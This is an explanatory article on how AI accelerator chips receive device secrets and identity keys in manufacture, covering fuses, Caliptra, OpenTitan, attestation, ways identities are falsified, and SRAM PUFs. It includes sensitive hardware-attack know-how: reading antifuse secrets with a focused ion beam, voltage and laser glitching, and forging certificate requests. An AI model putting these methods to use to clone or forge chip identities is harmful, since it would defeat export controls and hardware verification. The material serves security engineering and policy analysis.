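# How AI accelerators get their identity keys at manufacture: fuses, physically unclonable functions and factory injection

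## How a chip gets an identity, and the ways an identity can be false

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run neural networks; NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are the best-known kind. Factories make very large numbers of them with the same circuit design. Sometimes a buyer, cloud customer or export inspector needs to know which chip is at the other end of a network cable, or whether it is an accelerator at all. So during manufacture each chip acquires its own random number, the device secret, and derives from it a private signing key, the identity key. The manufacturer then signs a certificate for the matching public key. From then on, the chip can produce signatures that no other device should be able to produce.

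A chip usually gets the secret that identifies it in a factory that belongs to another company. A random number generator on the chip can make the secret, or a computer outside the chip can make it and write it in, which is called injection. Special circuits can also derive it from accidental differences in the silicon, without anyone writing it in. Each route gives different people a chance to copy the secret or to pass off a false key as a real one.

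Accelerator makers publish little about how they give chips their identities, so much of the detail has to come from two open designs. Caliptra is a root of trust, the small block of circuitry that starts first, holds the keys and checks what runs after it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it as a reusable part for CPUs, GPUs and accelerators, according to Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*. Its specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, is public, as are the circuit code and firmware. OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust that comes as a separate chip. Nuvoton makes the first one, which now ships in Chromebooks and should reach Google's data centres later in 2026, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). The project has published its circuits and also its factory procedure, which is described in OpenTitan's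 *Device Provisioning*. That procedure is for a small security chip, and a GPU maker may well do things differently.

### From design file to server

An imaginary accelerator, chip 17, begins as a design file at a company that most likely owns no factory. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which outside suppliers carry out every phase of manufacturing, from making the wafers to testing and packaging. At the file stage, nothing distinguishes chip 17 from other chips of the same design. If the designers put a secret key in the circuit itself (a class key), every chip of that design will contain the same key, and anyone who can read the design file can read it.

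The file goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. NVIDIA uses TSMC and Samsung, among others. The foundry turns the file into masks, which are patterned plates, and uses light to print the pattern repeatedly on a round wafer of silicon. Accelerator chips are large, so one wafer holds only a few dozen. Chip 17 is the seventeenth on its wafer, and it differs from the sixteenth only in microscopic manufacturing variations.

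The next step is wafer sort. Before the wafer is cut, test equipment powers up each die through fine probes and checks whether it works. This is the first time chip 17 runs, so it is also the first time the equipment can write anything into it. In the OpenTitan procedure, the tester sends the die a token that unlocks its test mode, calibrates its analog circuits, and then programs a device identifier into fuses, which are on-chip elements that an electric current permanently changes. The tester can then lock the die again, so that anyone who steals it between plants gets a part that will not respond. However, the tokens reach each die in cleartext, so the locks protect the die in transit but do much less to stop a dishonest operator at the wafer tester.

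A packaging plant then cuts the wafer and mounts chip 17 next to stacks of memory on a shared base of fine wiring. NVIDIA buys that memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung and uses a packaging technology called CoWoS. From here on the word "chip" is ambiguous, because chip 17 is now a package containing many pieces of silicon. The device secret may be in only one of them.

The final test comes next and is done through the contacts of the finished package, often by an OSAT, a contractor for assembly and test. In the OpenTitan procedure, this is when the device moves from its test state to its working state and receives its secrets and its certificate, a step called personalization. One sensible reason to wait this long is to avoid issuing certificates for dies that packaging ruins. Afterwards, a contract manufacturer solders chip 17 to a board and builds the board into a server. NVIDIA names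 Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble, test and package its final products.

By now several companies have handled chip 17, and the one named on its certificate may not be among them. OpenTitan's designers trust neither the foundry nor the OSAT to keep a secret. On the factory floor, they let only the chip under test and a server with an attached hardware security module (HSM) handle secrets. An HSM is a tamper-resistant computer that uses signing keys without ever releasing them. The designers still had to assume that the foundry and the OSAT do not collude to defeat the server's check that a chip is genuine, though they mention some mitigations.

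### Secret, key, certificate, challenge

The mechanism has a fixed order, and it helps to go through it slowly, because each kind of false identity attacks a different step.

A chip's identity starts with the device secret, *s*. In Caliptra, the seed for *s* is a string of 384 random bits, too many to guess. The fuses hold the seed only in scrambled form. Each time the chip powers up from cold, the hardware unscrambles the seed, uses it and wipes the unscrambled copy, so software can never read it.

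The chip computes a key pair from *s*. The same *s* gives the same pair at every start, so the chip does not need to store the private key. The public key can be shared freely, since nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from it. Caliptra derives two pairs, one for an elliptic-curve signature scheme and one for ML-DSA, a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers.

A stranger can't tell from a public key alone whose it is. So the chip sends its public key in a certificate signing request (CSR), and the manufacturer's certificate authority (CA) signs a device certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip of a given type. The CA consists of a signing key and the people and machines that operate it. For Caliptra, the key sits in a hardware security module (HSM) connected to the production line. Before signing, the CA needs reason to believe that the request came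 from a real chip, which the test floor has to supply. CHIPS Alliance sets Caliptra's device certificate to expire on 31 December 9999, so it effectively never expires.

Now somebody wants to check on chip 17. This verifier already holds the CA's public key. It picks a fresh random number *n*, the challenge, and sends it over. The chip appends a report *m* of its own state, chiefly hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the firmware it has loaded, and returns

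signature = Sign(private key, *n* ‖ *m*)

together with *m* and the certificate. The verifier tests the certificate against the CA's public key, and then the signature against the public key in the certificate. It looks up whether the manufacturer has revoked the certificate, and compares *m* with the firmware it is willing to accept. The whole exchange is called attestation. The challenge has to be new each time. If the verifier always sent the same number, anyone could record chip 17's answer once and play it back for ever.

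In Caliptra, the start-up code uses the identity key to certify a second key, which certifies a third that depends on the firmware, and so on down a short chain. A key near the end, rather than the identity key, signs the report that answers the challenge, and the verifier checks the chain back to the CA. The chain limits how often the chip has to use its most valuable key. It gives no protection if the device secret leaks, because whoever has the secret can produce the identity key and then their own chain beneath it, as CHIPS Alliance points out.

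According to Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), attestation also has a non-cryptographic requirement: the verifier must have something to grant or withhold. If it only writes the results to a log that nobody checks, attestation does nothing for security.

If all the checks pass, the verifier knows that the manufacturer's CA signed a certain public key and that something able to use the matching private key just answered. To conclude that chip 17 answered, the verifier must also assume that the private key exists only inside chip 17. No signature can establish this, because it depends on the chip's history, most of which took place in the factory.

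### What a serial number is worth

Chip 17 also has ordinary serial numbers on its package, on a sticker on the server, and probably in fuses that software can read. These are not enough, though relying on them would be much simpler.

A serial-number sticker can give a machine a false identity, because it can be moved from one machine to another. On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men connected with the server maker Supermicro, one of them a co-founder. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the defendants allegedly sent American-made servers through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where the servers were put in unmarked boxes and sent on to China, while dummies carrying their labels stayed behind. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed one defendant and an accomplice using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the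 dummies. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say the same dummies later fooled US Department of Commerce auditors. These are allegations, and they concern whole servers rather than chips, but the weakness of stickers doesn't depend on the outcome of the trial.

An electronic serial number can also be copied. If chip 17 gives its number to anyone who asks, any of them can program a cheap microcontroller in an empty box to return the same bytes. Making the number long and random does not help, because it can still be read. In the OpenTitan procedure, test equipment reads and logs each device identifier, so the test house has a complete list of valid ones. A readable identifier is fine for tracking stock, but a verifier who does not trust the device cannot use it to tell a genuine chip from a fake, because both can give the same reply.

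Signatures avoid this problem because chip 17 can show that it has the secret without revealing it. A serial number can then serve as a name for the key. In Caliptra's device certificate, the serial number in the name field is a hash of the public key, and a forger who copies it without the private key gains nothing. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a checked serial number can also reassure cloud customers that their work is running on the particular machine they were promised. That holds only if the operator has truthfully reported which machine it should be.

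Proposals to track, locate or license AI chips depend on identifying each chip by a key rather than a label. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* presents the hair dryer as the most exact picture so far of how American export controls work in practice. If the indictment is right, an inspector who compares stickers with a list can find nothing wrong while the accelerators run in another country. Licences are also becoming more specific. NVIDIA reports one from February 2026 that covers small amounts of its H200 accelerator for specific customers in China and requires an inspection in the United States before shipment. It also warns investors that licences can carry conditions on how customers install, maintain and use the products. Enforcing such a condition a year later requires a way to tell the licensed chips from all the others. A register of chips can provide this if each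 entry is a public key and each private key is in exactly one accelerator. If two devices share a key, the register counts them as one. If a certified key is not in any accelerator, an owner can use it to keep accounting for hardware that he sold long ago. A scheme that locates chips by timing their signed replies locates whatever holds the key, which is certain to be the accelerator only if nothing else holds that key.

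### Five things that can happen to chip 17

A laboratory buys chip 17, strips off the package, reads the fuses under an electron microscope and works out how to unscramble the data. This is extraction, because the device secret is now outside the chip. The laboratory can now use the secret to deceive a verifier, but it has not done so yet.

Then it loads the secret into chip 18. Both chips now identify themselves as chip 17, the same certificate works for both, and a verifier checking either one finds nothing wrong. This is called cloning, and it requires the secret, but the cloner need not have extracted it. CHIPS Alliance tells chip vendors to ask whether the equipment that injects secrets could write the same one into several devices. If it did, chips 17 and 18 would share an identity from manufacture.

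Forgery does not require chip 17's secret. Suppose a technician at final test generates a key pair on his own computer, intercepts chip 17's signing request, and forwards one containing his own public key instead. The CA signs it, and the technician now has a valid device certificate for an accelerator that does not exist. CHIPS Alliance says the first version of Caliptra could not by itself prevent an adversary in the supply chain from submitting his own request to the vendor's CA in this way. A forger could also steal the manufacturer's CA signing key and then certify as many nonexistent accelerators as he liked.

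In a substitution, a repair shop might unsolder chip 17 from the board on which it was sold and solder it to a different one. This takes a hot-air tool and doesn't require knowing any secrets. The chip's key still works and its certificate is still good, but the record that ties its identity to the original board, server and customer address is now false.

Overproduction happens before any of this. Suppose the foundry runs one more wafer than the designer ordered, and chip 17 is on it. The chip computes as well as any other, but whether it also gets an identity depends on the personalization station. If the station certifies every chip the test line sends it, and nobody compares the number of certificates with the number of chips ordered, chip 17 gets a device secret and a certificate like any other chip, again without a secret having leaked.

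Three of the five ways an identity can be false (forgery, substitution and overproduction) can succeed while the device secret stays safe. Much of the engineering literature is about keeping secrets inside silicon. Better fuses and circuits make extraction harder, along with the cloning that depends on it, but they don't stop a technician from swapping a signing request.

CHIPS Alliance has set down what a good identity would look like. In the Caliptra specification the identity key and its certificate go by the name IDevID, and an ideal IDevID has four properties. Nothing except Caliptra itself, while in its manufacturing state, can alter it. Nothing that is not a Caliptra block in that class of device can impersonate it. Nobody can clone it to further devices of the same class. And nobody can extract the private key. The five failures line up with these properties less neatly than one might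 hope:

| Failure | Does it need chip 17's secret? | Property it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | It obtains the secret | Not extractable |
| Cloning | Yes | Not cloneable |
| Forgery | No | Not open to impersonation |
| Substitution | No | Not alterable, if someone changes the identity inside a chip; none, if someone moves the whole chip |
| Overproduction | No | None |

Under a literal reading of the specification, a clone that runs on a laptop counts as impersonation because a laptop is not a device of the same class. Forgery can also involve alteration, and CHIPS Alliance asks whether the machines between the chip and the HSM could "alter or impersonate" the request.

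The cases in the bottom two rows would satisfy all four properties and still mislead a regulator. When the repair shop moves chip 17 to another board, the chip's identity stays exactly as the manufacturer made it. A surplus chip from an unordered wafer is a real Caliptra device of the right class, with a key that nobody has copied. The four properties concern the relation between a key and a chip, and were never meant to cover how many chips there are or where they have gone.

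Caliptra does not promise all four properties either. Its threat model excludes attacks that open the package, although the same document lists fuse analysis as a danger to the stored seed and recommends shielding the fuses. CHIPS Alliance concedes that version 1.0 alone does not fully deliver the properties; version 2.0 adds integrity protection for the signing request. The specification also excludes test and initialization after manufacture, which the OSAT handles, and operational security during manufacturing, which the same document describes as critical. A maker could therefore build Caliptra into an accelerator unmodified and still leak the secret or certify the wrong key during final test.

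## Secrets stored in one-time fuses

An AI accelerator has to compute the same identity key every time it is switched on, so it needs a device secret that survives without power. Flash memory can store one, but it is expensive to add to a processor. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of eleven extra masks in a 90-nanometre process. A separate flash chip on the board is cheap, but an attacker can unsolder it and read it. Masks can also print fixed bits into the silicon, but every chip then gets the same bits. For a small secret that differs from chip to chip, designers commonly use one-time-programmable memory, an array of elements that an electrical pulse can permanently change.

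### How a fuse or an antifuse holds a bit

The classic eFuse is a narrow strip of polysilicon coated with silicide, a compound of silicon and metal that conducts much better than the polysilicon under it. A strong current pushes the silicide's atoms towards one end of the strip until a gap opens in the coating. The strip still conducts, but its resistance is much higher. In one design that Zonenberg and colleagues cite, it rises from 150 ohms to more than 3,000. *A compact eFUSE programmable array memory for SOI CMOS* (2007), a paper from IBM, reports a pulse of 20 microseconds at 1.5 volts. At that rate, a tester could burn the 256 or so ones in a random 512-bit number, one after another, in about 5 milliseconds.

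Then chipmakers began to build transistor gates from metal, and they could no longer use the polysilicon strip as a fuse. Design & Reuse's *A Look at Metal eFuses* describes the metal fuses that Intel and TSMC used instead, including those in an Intel processor from about 2009. A metal fuse works much like a car fuse, in that a current breaks a thin wire. Today's accelerators are made with newer metal-gate processes, so they presumably use metal fuses or antifuses.

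An antifuse consists of two conductors separated by a very thin insulating layer. A pulse of roughly 6 to 10 volts breaks the layer down and leaves a permanent conducting path through it. In modern designs the layer is the oxide under a transistor's gate, which the factory has to make anyway. The RP2350, a cheap microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, uses one such design. Each of its memory cells is a single transistor with thick oxide over most of its length and thin oxide at one end. To write a one, the chip applies a voltage high enough to rupture the thin oxide but too low to damage the thick oxide. To read the cell, the chip applies an ordinary voltage to the gate. If the thin oxide has broken, the voltage reaches the output line and pulls it high. Otherwise the line stays low.

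A sensing circuit reads an eFuse by comparing its resistance with that of a reference resistor, whose value lies between those of an intact fuse and a blown one. If the tester burns a fuse poorly, its resistance may end up close to the reference, where a change in temperature or supply voltage could change the reading. In a 2008 IBM patent application, Aipperspach, Kirihata and colleagues describe a way to screen fuses by resistance. If a fuse looks blown when compared with one reference resistor, the circuit compares it with another.

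A misread fuse matters more for a secret than for most data, because a single wrong bit in the seed produces an unrelated key pair. If each fuse had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being misread at each start, a chip with a 512-bit seed would compute the wrong identity key about once in every 200 starts. The wrong key would not match the certificate, so a verifier would reject a genuine chip. To prevent this, designers can add check bits that let the hardware correct a misread. The RP2350's array has 4,096 rows of 24 bits, and software can use each row either as 24 plain bits or as 16 bits of data with error correction.

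If one bit of a random seed fails to burn, the error does no harm as long as the bit always reads the same and the chip computes its public key afterwards from the seed it reads. The seed is then just a slightly different random number. The error matters only if the bit reads one way at the factory and another way in the data centre, because the chip would then compute a different key.

### Power-up and locking

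The chip copies the fuse values into registers once, at power-up, rather than sensing the fuses every time it needs a value. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* describes how this works for Caliptra, an open root of trust. A small state machine waits until the power is stable and then signals that it is ready for the fuse values. The surrounding chip writes them into Caliptra's registers and sets a flag when it has finished, which allows Caliptra's processor to start running. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification*, the registers then accept no more fuse values until the next power cycle, so firmware that loads later can't substitute a different seed.

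The fuses also need a lock. Nobody can turn a one back into a zero, but any remaining zero can still be burned into a one. Without a lock, someone on the test floor could burn every remaining zero in the seeds of chips 17 and 18, leaving both with the same string of ones. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes fuse memory divided into partitions, each with room for a digest, a short fingerprint of its contents. Writing the digest prevents this tampering by blocking further writes to the partition for the life of the chip, although some partitions can be erased when the chip goes out of service. When Caliptra's start-up code programs the seed, it triggers the digest immediately after writing the last word.

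Chips use separate measures to block later reads of these secrets. Caliptra wipes the seed after each use. It also replaces the device secrets with fixed dummy values when the chip switches into debug mode, so an engineer with a debugger sees nothing useful. The RP2350 instead sets read permissions for each page of fuse memory.

These read locks are ordinary logic, and the locked bits are still in the array. In August 2024, Raspberry Pi tested its own locks by offering $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret from the RP2350's one-time memory. Nobody succeeded within the month, and the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company then received four valid entries. All four required physical access to the chip.

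Three of the winners attacked the chip without examining its antifuses. Aedan Cullen disturbed the power supply while the chip was copying its security settings out of the array. The chip read the wrong settings and started with debugging enabled, which made the secret easy to dump. The other two disrupted the start-up code, one with a dip in the supply voltage and one with a laser pulse, so that the chip ran software it should have rejected. Hextree, a team that Raspberry Pi had commissioned separately, found that well-timed electromagnetic pulses could stop a page from locking. A fuse block that a data sheet calls secure may therefore still be vulnerable during the few microseconds when the chip reads values from it.

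The same tricks would probably gain an attacker less against Caliptra, because its software cannot read the unscrambled secret. But no one has confirmed this by running the same contest on an accelerator.

### When the factory burns the fuses

A tester usually burns the fuses in stages, and the device secret tends to come late. In the OpenTitan procedure, a chip gets its identifier at wafer sort and its secrets at final test, after packaging. The Caliptra guide has a similar split. The tester first burns the tokens that later move the chip from one state to the next, while the chip is still in its open test state. The chip receives its seed only after it moves to a manufacturing state. CHIPS Alliance leaves the timing to the chip's maker, and its sample sequence is written as if all the steps took place at final test.

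Burning fuses on a tester has electrical advantages over burning them in a customer's server. The pulse may need a higher voltage than the chip normally runs on, which a tester can supply cleanly, and the tester can immediately check whether each bit was programmed correctly. A vendor's article on Design & Reuse claims that programming conventional one-time memories in the field commonly loses 1 to 2% of parts. The vendor was selling a rival fuse, so the figure deserves some suspicion.

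Electrical limits may not require eFuses to be programmed before packaging. According to an industry blog republished by Design & Reuse, most eFuses can only be programmed on the wafer because their power requirements are so strict. But the blog compares eFuses unfavourably with other memories, and this restriction is at least not universal. *A Commercial Field-Programmable Dense eFUSE Array Memory with 99.999% Sense Yield* describes an eFuse array for a 45-nanometre process that its title calls field-programmable.

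If burning the seed into the fuses fails at wafer sort, the maker loses one die. After packaging, a failed burn could also lose the memory stacks beside the die and the wiring underneath. But burning the seed at wafer sort makes it harder to keep secret, because the chip's test circuits are open at that stage and can expose almost anything on the die. In the Caliptra guide's table of permissions, the tester can access the internal test structures in the open test state but not in the manufacturing state. Waiting for the manufacturing state therefore keeps the seed out of any chip whose internals the tester can freely read.

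### What a laboratory can read

Someone who owns the chip and is willing to destroy it can bypass the locks and examine the fuse array directly. How hard this is depends on the type of fuse element.

| Element | What changes when it holds a one | What shows the change |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-cut metal link (older chips) | A visible cut in the top layer | An optical microscope |
| Metal fuse | A broken wire | Usually an electron microscope, after removing any layers above |
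| Polysilicon eFuse | A gap in the silicide coating | An electron microscope, after removing the layers above |
| Gate-oxide antifuse | A break in a layer about a nanometre thick | Until recently, only slow methods that work on a bit or a few bits at a time |

The last row shows why antifuses had a reputation for security. The broken spot is too small for an ordinary scanning electron microscope to resolve, so an attacker needs a transmission electron microscope and must cut a thin slice for each bit or few neighbouring bits. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that each slice takes about a day of laboratory time and costs several thousand dollars, and that a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars. Vendors went further and called the contents virtually impossible to detect. The same researchers know of a security-testing firm that assumed an attacker could read eFuses but treated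 antifuses as safe.

The fourth winning entry in Raspberry Pi's contest damaged much of that reputation. Zonenberg's team, at the security company IOActive, exposed the RP2350's antifuse array and scanned it with a focused ion beam, a standard tool for finding faults in chips. The beam leaves electric charge on each contact it passes over. The charge drains away where an antifuse has broken down and stays where it is intact, so the two cases appear as light and dark spots in the image. The break itself remains invisible, but the attacker can detect it by its electrical effect.

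The team needed two practice chips and about three days to learn how addresses map to positions in the array. They estimate that each later target would take a day of preparation and a few hours on the ion beam. As a demonstration, they imaged an area of 4,096 bits in about an hour. The machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but university laboratories rent one out for around $200 an hour, or roughly double that with an operator. A few hours would cost perhaps one or two thousand dollars, compared with half a million by the old method. IOActive's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025) says the attack takes "a matter of days" for someone with the equipment.

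Raspberry Pi wrote, however, that IOActive had "(almost)" demonstrated the extraction. Two neighbouring cells in this array share one contact, so the image shows only whether at least one of them holds a one.

How much that protects the key depends on what the neighbouring cells hold. If a designer filled 256 such pairs with 512 random bits, about a quarter of the pairs, or 64, would show as zero and reveal both of their bits. Each of the other 192 would leave three possibilities, so an attacker would still face about 3 to the power of 192 combinations, far too many to try. But if the key occupies one cell of each pair and the other cells are blank, the image shows the key directly. Zonenberg and colleagues think this arrangement is very likely in practice, because a page of this memory will often hold only a single key.

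Designers can take advantage of the limit. If they store every bit next to its opposite, every pair contains exactly one 1, so all the pairs look the same. Raspberry Pi recommends storing a larger block of data this way and hashing it to get the secret, in case someone learns to read the two bits in some pairs separately, which the IOActive team was already working on.

The chip was a microcontroller made on a 40-nanometre process, several generations older than those used for current accelerators. The researchers believe the physics applies broadly to antifuses across foundries and processes, but at the time of the announcement they had not tested any other antifuse block or process. An accelerator's antifuse array may or may not be harder to image. Even so, the word "antifuse" on a data sheet no longer seems enough to establish that stored secrets can't be read out.

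Forging a chip's identity also costs more than the contest attack, in which the owner loses only a cheap microcontroller. The owner of chip 17 has to sacrifice an expensive accelerator to get a secret that belongs only to that chip. That is a poor trade for someone who wants computing power, but it could be a good one for someone who has to keep proving that chip 17 is still in its rack.

### Encrypting the seed under a class key

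Zonenberg and colleagues advise designers to assume that an attacker can dump any memory on a chip, and to encrypt what they store there. Memory arrays are easy to find because their layout is so regular, whereas a decryption circuit can be scattered among millions of other gates with nothing to distinguish it.

Caliptra follows this approach. The fuses hold a seed, *F*, and the hardware turns it into the device secret, *s*, using a 256-bit obfuscation key, *K*:

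*s* = Decrypt(*K*, *F*)

At a cold start, Caliptra receives *K* from the surrounding circuitry and *F* from the fuse registers. A dedicated engine decrypts *F* into a slot that software can use but can't read. The start-up code then has the hardware derive the identity key from the slot's contents, and issues a command that clears *F* and *K* from their registers until the next cold start.

CHIPS Alliance calls the fuse contents ciphertext, which is slightly misleading because the factory need not encrypt anything. When Caliptra's start-up code programs the fuses, it takes 512 random bits from the chip's own generator and burns them in unencrypted. Another passage in the specification still gives the length as 384 bits, and the factory can also supply the seed from outside. Decrypting the random number in the fuses, *F*, with the key *K* gives another random number, *s*, which is the device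 secret. Even a machine that writes *F* into the fuses can't compute *s* without *K*.

Everything then depends on whether *K* is the same in every chip. If the designers wire *K* into the circuit, it is a class key. A toy version with four bits shows the effect. For the decryption, compare *K* and *F* bit by bit, and write 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. (The real engine uses a proper cipher.)

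| Chip | Kind of key | *K* | Seed in fuses, *F* | Device secret, *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Class key | 1011 | 0110 | 1101 |
| 18 | Class key | 1011 | 0110 | 1101 |
| 17 | Chip-unique key | 1011 | 0110 | 1101 |
| 18 | Chip-unique key | 0010 | 0110 | 0100 |

Chips with the same seed have the same secret, identity key and public key if they use a class key, but different ones if they use a chip-unique key, even though their fuses are identical. Two random 512-bit seeds almost certainly won't match by chance, so the cases in the upper half of the table are caused by a person or a faulty machine.

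According to a footnote in the specification, *K* may be a secret common to the chip class or may come from a chip-unique PUF, a circuit that draws on variation in the silicon, "with the latter preferred". However, the specification's threat table lists only the class key as the protection against someone who plants false seeds during manufacture.

A class key does protect against people who see only the fuse values. A clerk at the test house with a log of every seed the plant has burned can't compute a single identity key from it. The secret is also hidden from the chip's other circuits, which carry *F* to Caliptra at power-up, and CHIPS Alliance lists tampering on that path as one of the threats the key addresses. A laboratory that images the fuses as IOActive did gets *F* but still needs the class key. If each product line has its own class key, a seed copied from one design into another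 produces a different identity there.

This scheme does not protect against someone who can both read and write fuses. An operator who burns chip 17's seed into a blank chip of the same design can clone it without knowing *K* or *s*. A chip-unique key would prevent this.

It also doesn't stop someone who has both the seed and the circuit design, because the design contains *K*. CHIPS Alliance recommends that designers set *K* as late as possible, ideally just before they hand over the finished design, and keep it secret. But the foundry needs the design to make the chip, and so do some of the designer's own staff and possibly its contractors. An outsider could also recover *K* by tracing the circuits of a chip he has bought. That would be slow and expensive, but he would only need to do it once, since every chip of that design contains the same *K*. He could then derive a chip's private key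 from any seed he reads. If he had the clerk's old log of seeds, he could work out the device secrets of chips already running in data centres.

Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the package, so the company that builds Caliptra into its chip is responsible for physical countermeasures. NCC Group (2023) limited its review of Caliptra to the start-up code and firmware. How well an accelerator's seed would withstand an ion beam therefore depends on the fuse block its maker chose and any shielding over it.

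## Deriving a stable key from silicon variation

Fuses keep their bits when the chip has no power, so a laboratory can take its time imaging them. A physically unclonable function (PUF) leaves much less to image. It is a circuit whose output depends on accidental differences between transistors, so two chips with the same design give different outputs. The chip can compute a secret from that output at power-up and wipe the secret after use, so no part of the chip stores it while the power is off. But the output changes slightly from one power-up to the next, and a key must be the same every time.

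Some PUFs authenticate a chip without producing a key. In a challenge-response scheme, a verifier sends the circuit a number, perhaps 128 bits long, and the circuit returns a short answer, often a single bit. The manufacturer records many challenges and answers before the chip ships. Later, a verifier sends some unused challenges and accepts the chip if nearly all the answers match, so a few wrong bits do no harm. But each verifier needs access to the manufacturer's list. *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation* (Delvaux, Gu and colleagues, 2015) also points out that the answers are strongly correlated, because a small number of circuit elements produces all of them. Attackers can use these correlations to predict answers they have never seen.

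A PUF used to generate keys is usually an array of cells that each supply about one bit. The chip reads the array and derives one key from the whole reading. This suits device certificates, since any verifier with the CA's public key can check the resulting signatures. However, every bit of the key has to be correct.

### Why a memory cell starts with the same value

One common PUF for keys is a block of SRAM, the fast memory that processors use for caches. An SRAM cell stores its bit in two inverters connected in a loop. An inverter outputs the opposite of its input, so the loop can settle in either of two states, which stand for one and zero. Writing to the cell normally sets its state. When power first arrives, nothing has been written, and both inverters' outputs start to rise at once. The inverters have the same design, but one has a transistor that switches on at a slightly lower voltage,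 so its output rises faster and forces the other's low. This mismatch is permanent, so the cell usually settles in the same state each time it powers up.

In some cells the inverters are so evenly matched that electrical noise decides the outcome. Delvaux and colleagues describe a simple model of this. Each cell has a fixed mismatch *v*, and each power-up adds a random noise value. The cell reads one if the sum exceeds a threshold *T*, and zero otherwise. The chance that a reading differs from the cell's preferred value is

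Φ(−|*v* − *T*| / σ)

where σ is the typical size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A cell whose mismatch lies three σ from the threshold flips about once in 740 power-ups. One that lies half a σ away flips in 31% of them. An average error rate therefore hides a mixture of many cells that almost never flip and a few that flip constantly.

Temperature changes the transistors on the two sides of a cell by slightly different amounts, which can flip the cell's startup value if the sides are closely matched. Supply voltage matters less because the cell is symmetrical, so a change affects both sides alike. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) reports that varying the supply between 3.125 and 3.5 volts had a negligible effect on three microcontroller boards, with 262,144 cells read on each. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019)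 also treats temperature as the main concern and describes tests of 23 microcontrollers from −15 to 80 °C.

Ageing weakens a cell's tendency to start at a particular value if the cell keeps holding that value. A transistor that stays switched on gradually needs a higher voltage to switch on. In a cell that starts at zero and keeps holding zero, the transistor that stays on is the one that switched on first at power-up, so it slowly loses its advantage. By the same reasoning, a cell that keeps holding the opposite of its start-up value should become more stable.

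Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* by switching sixteen Arduino boards on and off for two years at room temperature. Each board's microcontroller powered up about 11 million times. The researchers compared 1 kilobyte of its memory with their first reading.

| Average over sixteen boards | Start | After two years |
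|---|---|---|
| Bits that differ from the same board's first reading | 2.49% | 2.97% |
| Cells that gave the same value in 1,000 consecutive readings | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Bits that read one | 62.70% | 62.70% |
| Bits that differ between two boards | 46.79% | 46.80% |

The last row is below the ideal 50% because the cells are biased towards starting at one. Two unrelated cells that each start at one 62.7% of the time differ 2 × 0.627 × 0.373 of the time, or 46.8%. These figures are therefore no evidence that the boards share a pattern beyond that bias.

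The errors grew faster in the first year than in the second. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cells that ageing has brought close to balance, which sometimes start at the opposite value, so that the other transistor ages instead. An earlier accelerated test used harsh conditions to imitate two years of wear on chips made with a 65-nanometre process. The error rate in that test rose from 5.3% to 7.2%, and after comparing it with their own result, Wang and colleagues conclude that such tests overstate the damage. They worked for Intrinsic-ID, which sells SRAM PUFs, and their evidence comes from microcontrollers that run at 5 volts.

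An accelerator runs hot for years and has much smaller transistors. Wang and colleagues note that newer gate insulation causes a similar ageing effect in the other type of transistor in the cell. They cite an ageing study of FinFETs, the type of transistor in recent processors, but it used simulation. An accelerator maker would have to measure the error rate on its own process, at its own operating temperatures, before choosing an error-correction scheme.

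### Choosing the cells

The factory takes the reference reading in a step called enrolment, when it can also reduce later errors. If the tester reads each cell several times and records the majority value, it is less likely to record a chance flip instead of the cell's usual value. It can also reject unstable cells and store a list of the ones to use. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* found that using ten readings to select cells gave fewer errors than a majority vote over nine.

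Testing a chip over more power cycles catches more of its unstable cells. In *A Proof of Concept SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function (PUF) Key Generation Mechanism* (2019), discarding erratic cells brought the error rate down to about 1% after four power cycles, below 0.1% after 25 and to 0.01% after 1,000. At that last rate, a 128-bit reading would still contain at least one error about once in 80 starts, and 1,000 power cycles per chip take a lot of time on an expensive tester. The selected cells must also stay stable in conditions that the tester does not reproduce. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) reports that selected cells in a small microcontroller had a flip rate of 1% at 25 °C, 1.33% at 40 to 80 °C and 1.667% after only five hours of ageing.

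Selection makes the chip's readings more reliable but, less obviously, can also make its cells easier to guess, as Delvaux and colleagues were the first to demonstrate. If ones are more common than zeros, they are even more common among the most stable cells. Under the model above, suppose 60% of all cells prefer one and the factory keeps the most stable third. About 68% of the kept cells will then prefer one, so an attacker who guesses "one" every time will be right more often.

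### Correcting errors with public data

Correcting the remaining errors requires an error-correcting code. This is a list of permitted bit strings, called codewords, that differ from each other in many places. A decoder can recover a slightly damaged codeword by finding the nearest one on the list. A five-fold repetition code has just two codewords, 00000 and 11111, and the decoder chooses between them by majority vote.

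The obstacle is that a PUF reading is not a codeword. It is whatever the silicon happens to give. The usual solution, called the code-offset construction, is to publish the difference between the reading and a codeword. At enrolment the chip takes its reference reading *x*, picks a random codeword *c*, and computes the helper data

*w* = *x* XOR *c*

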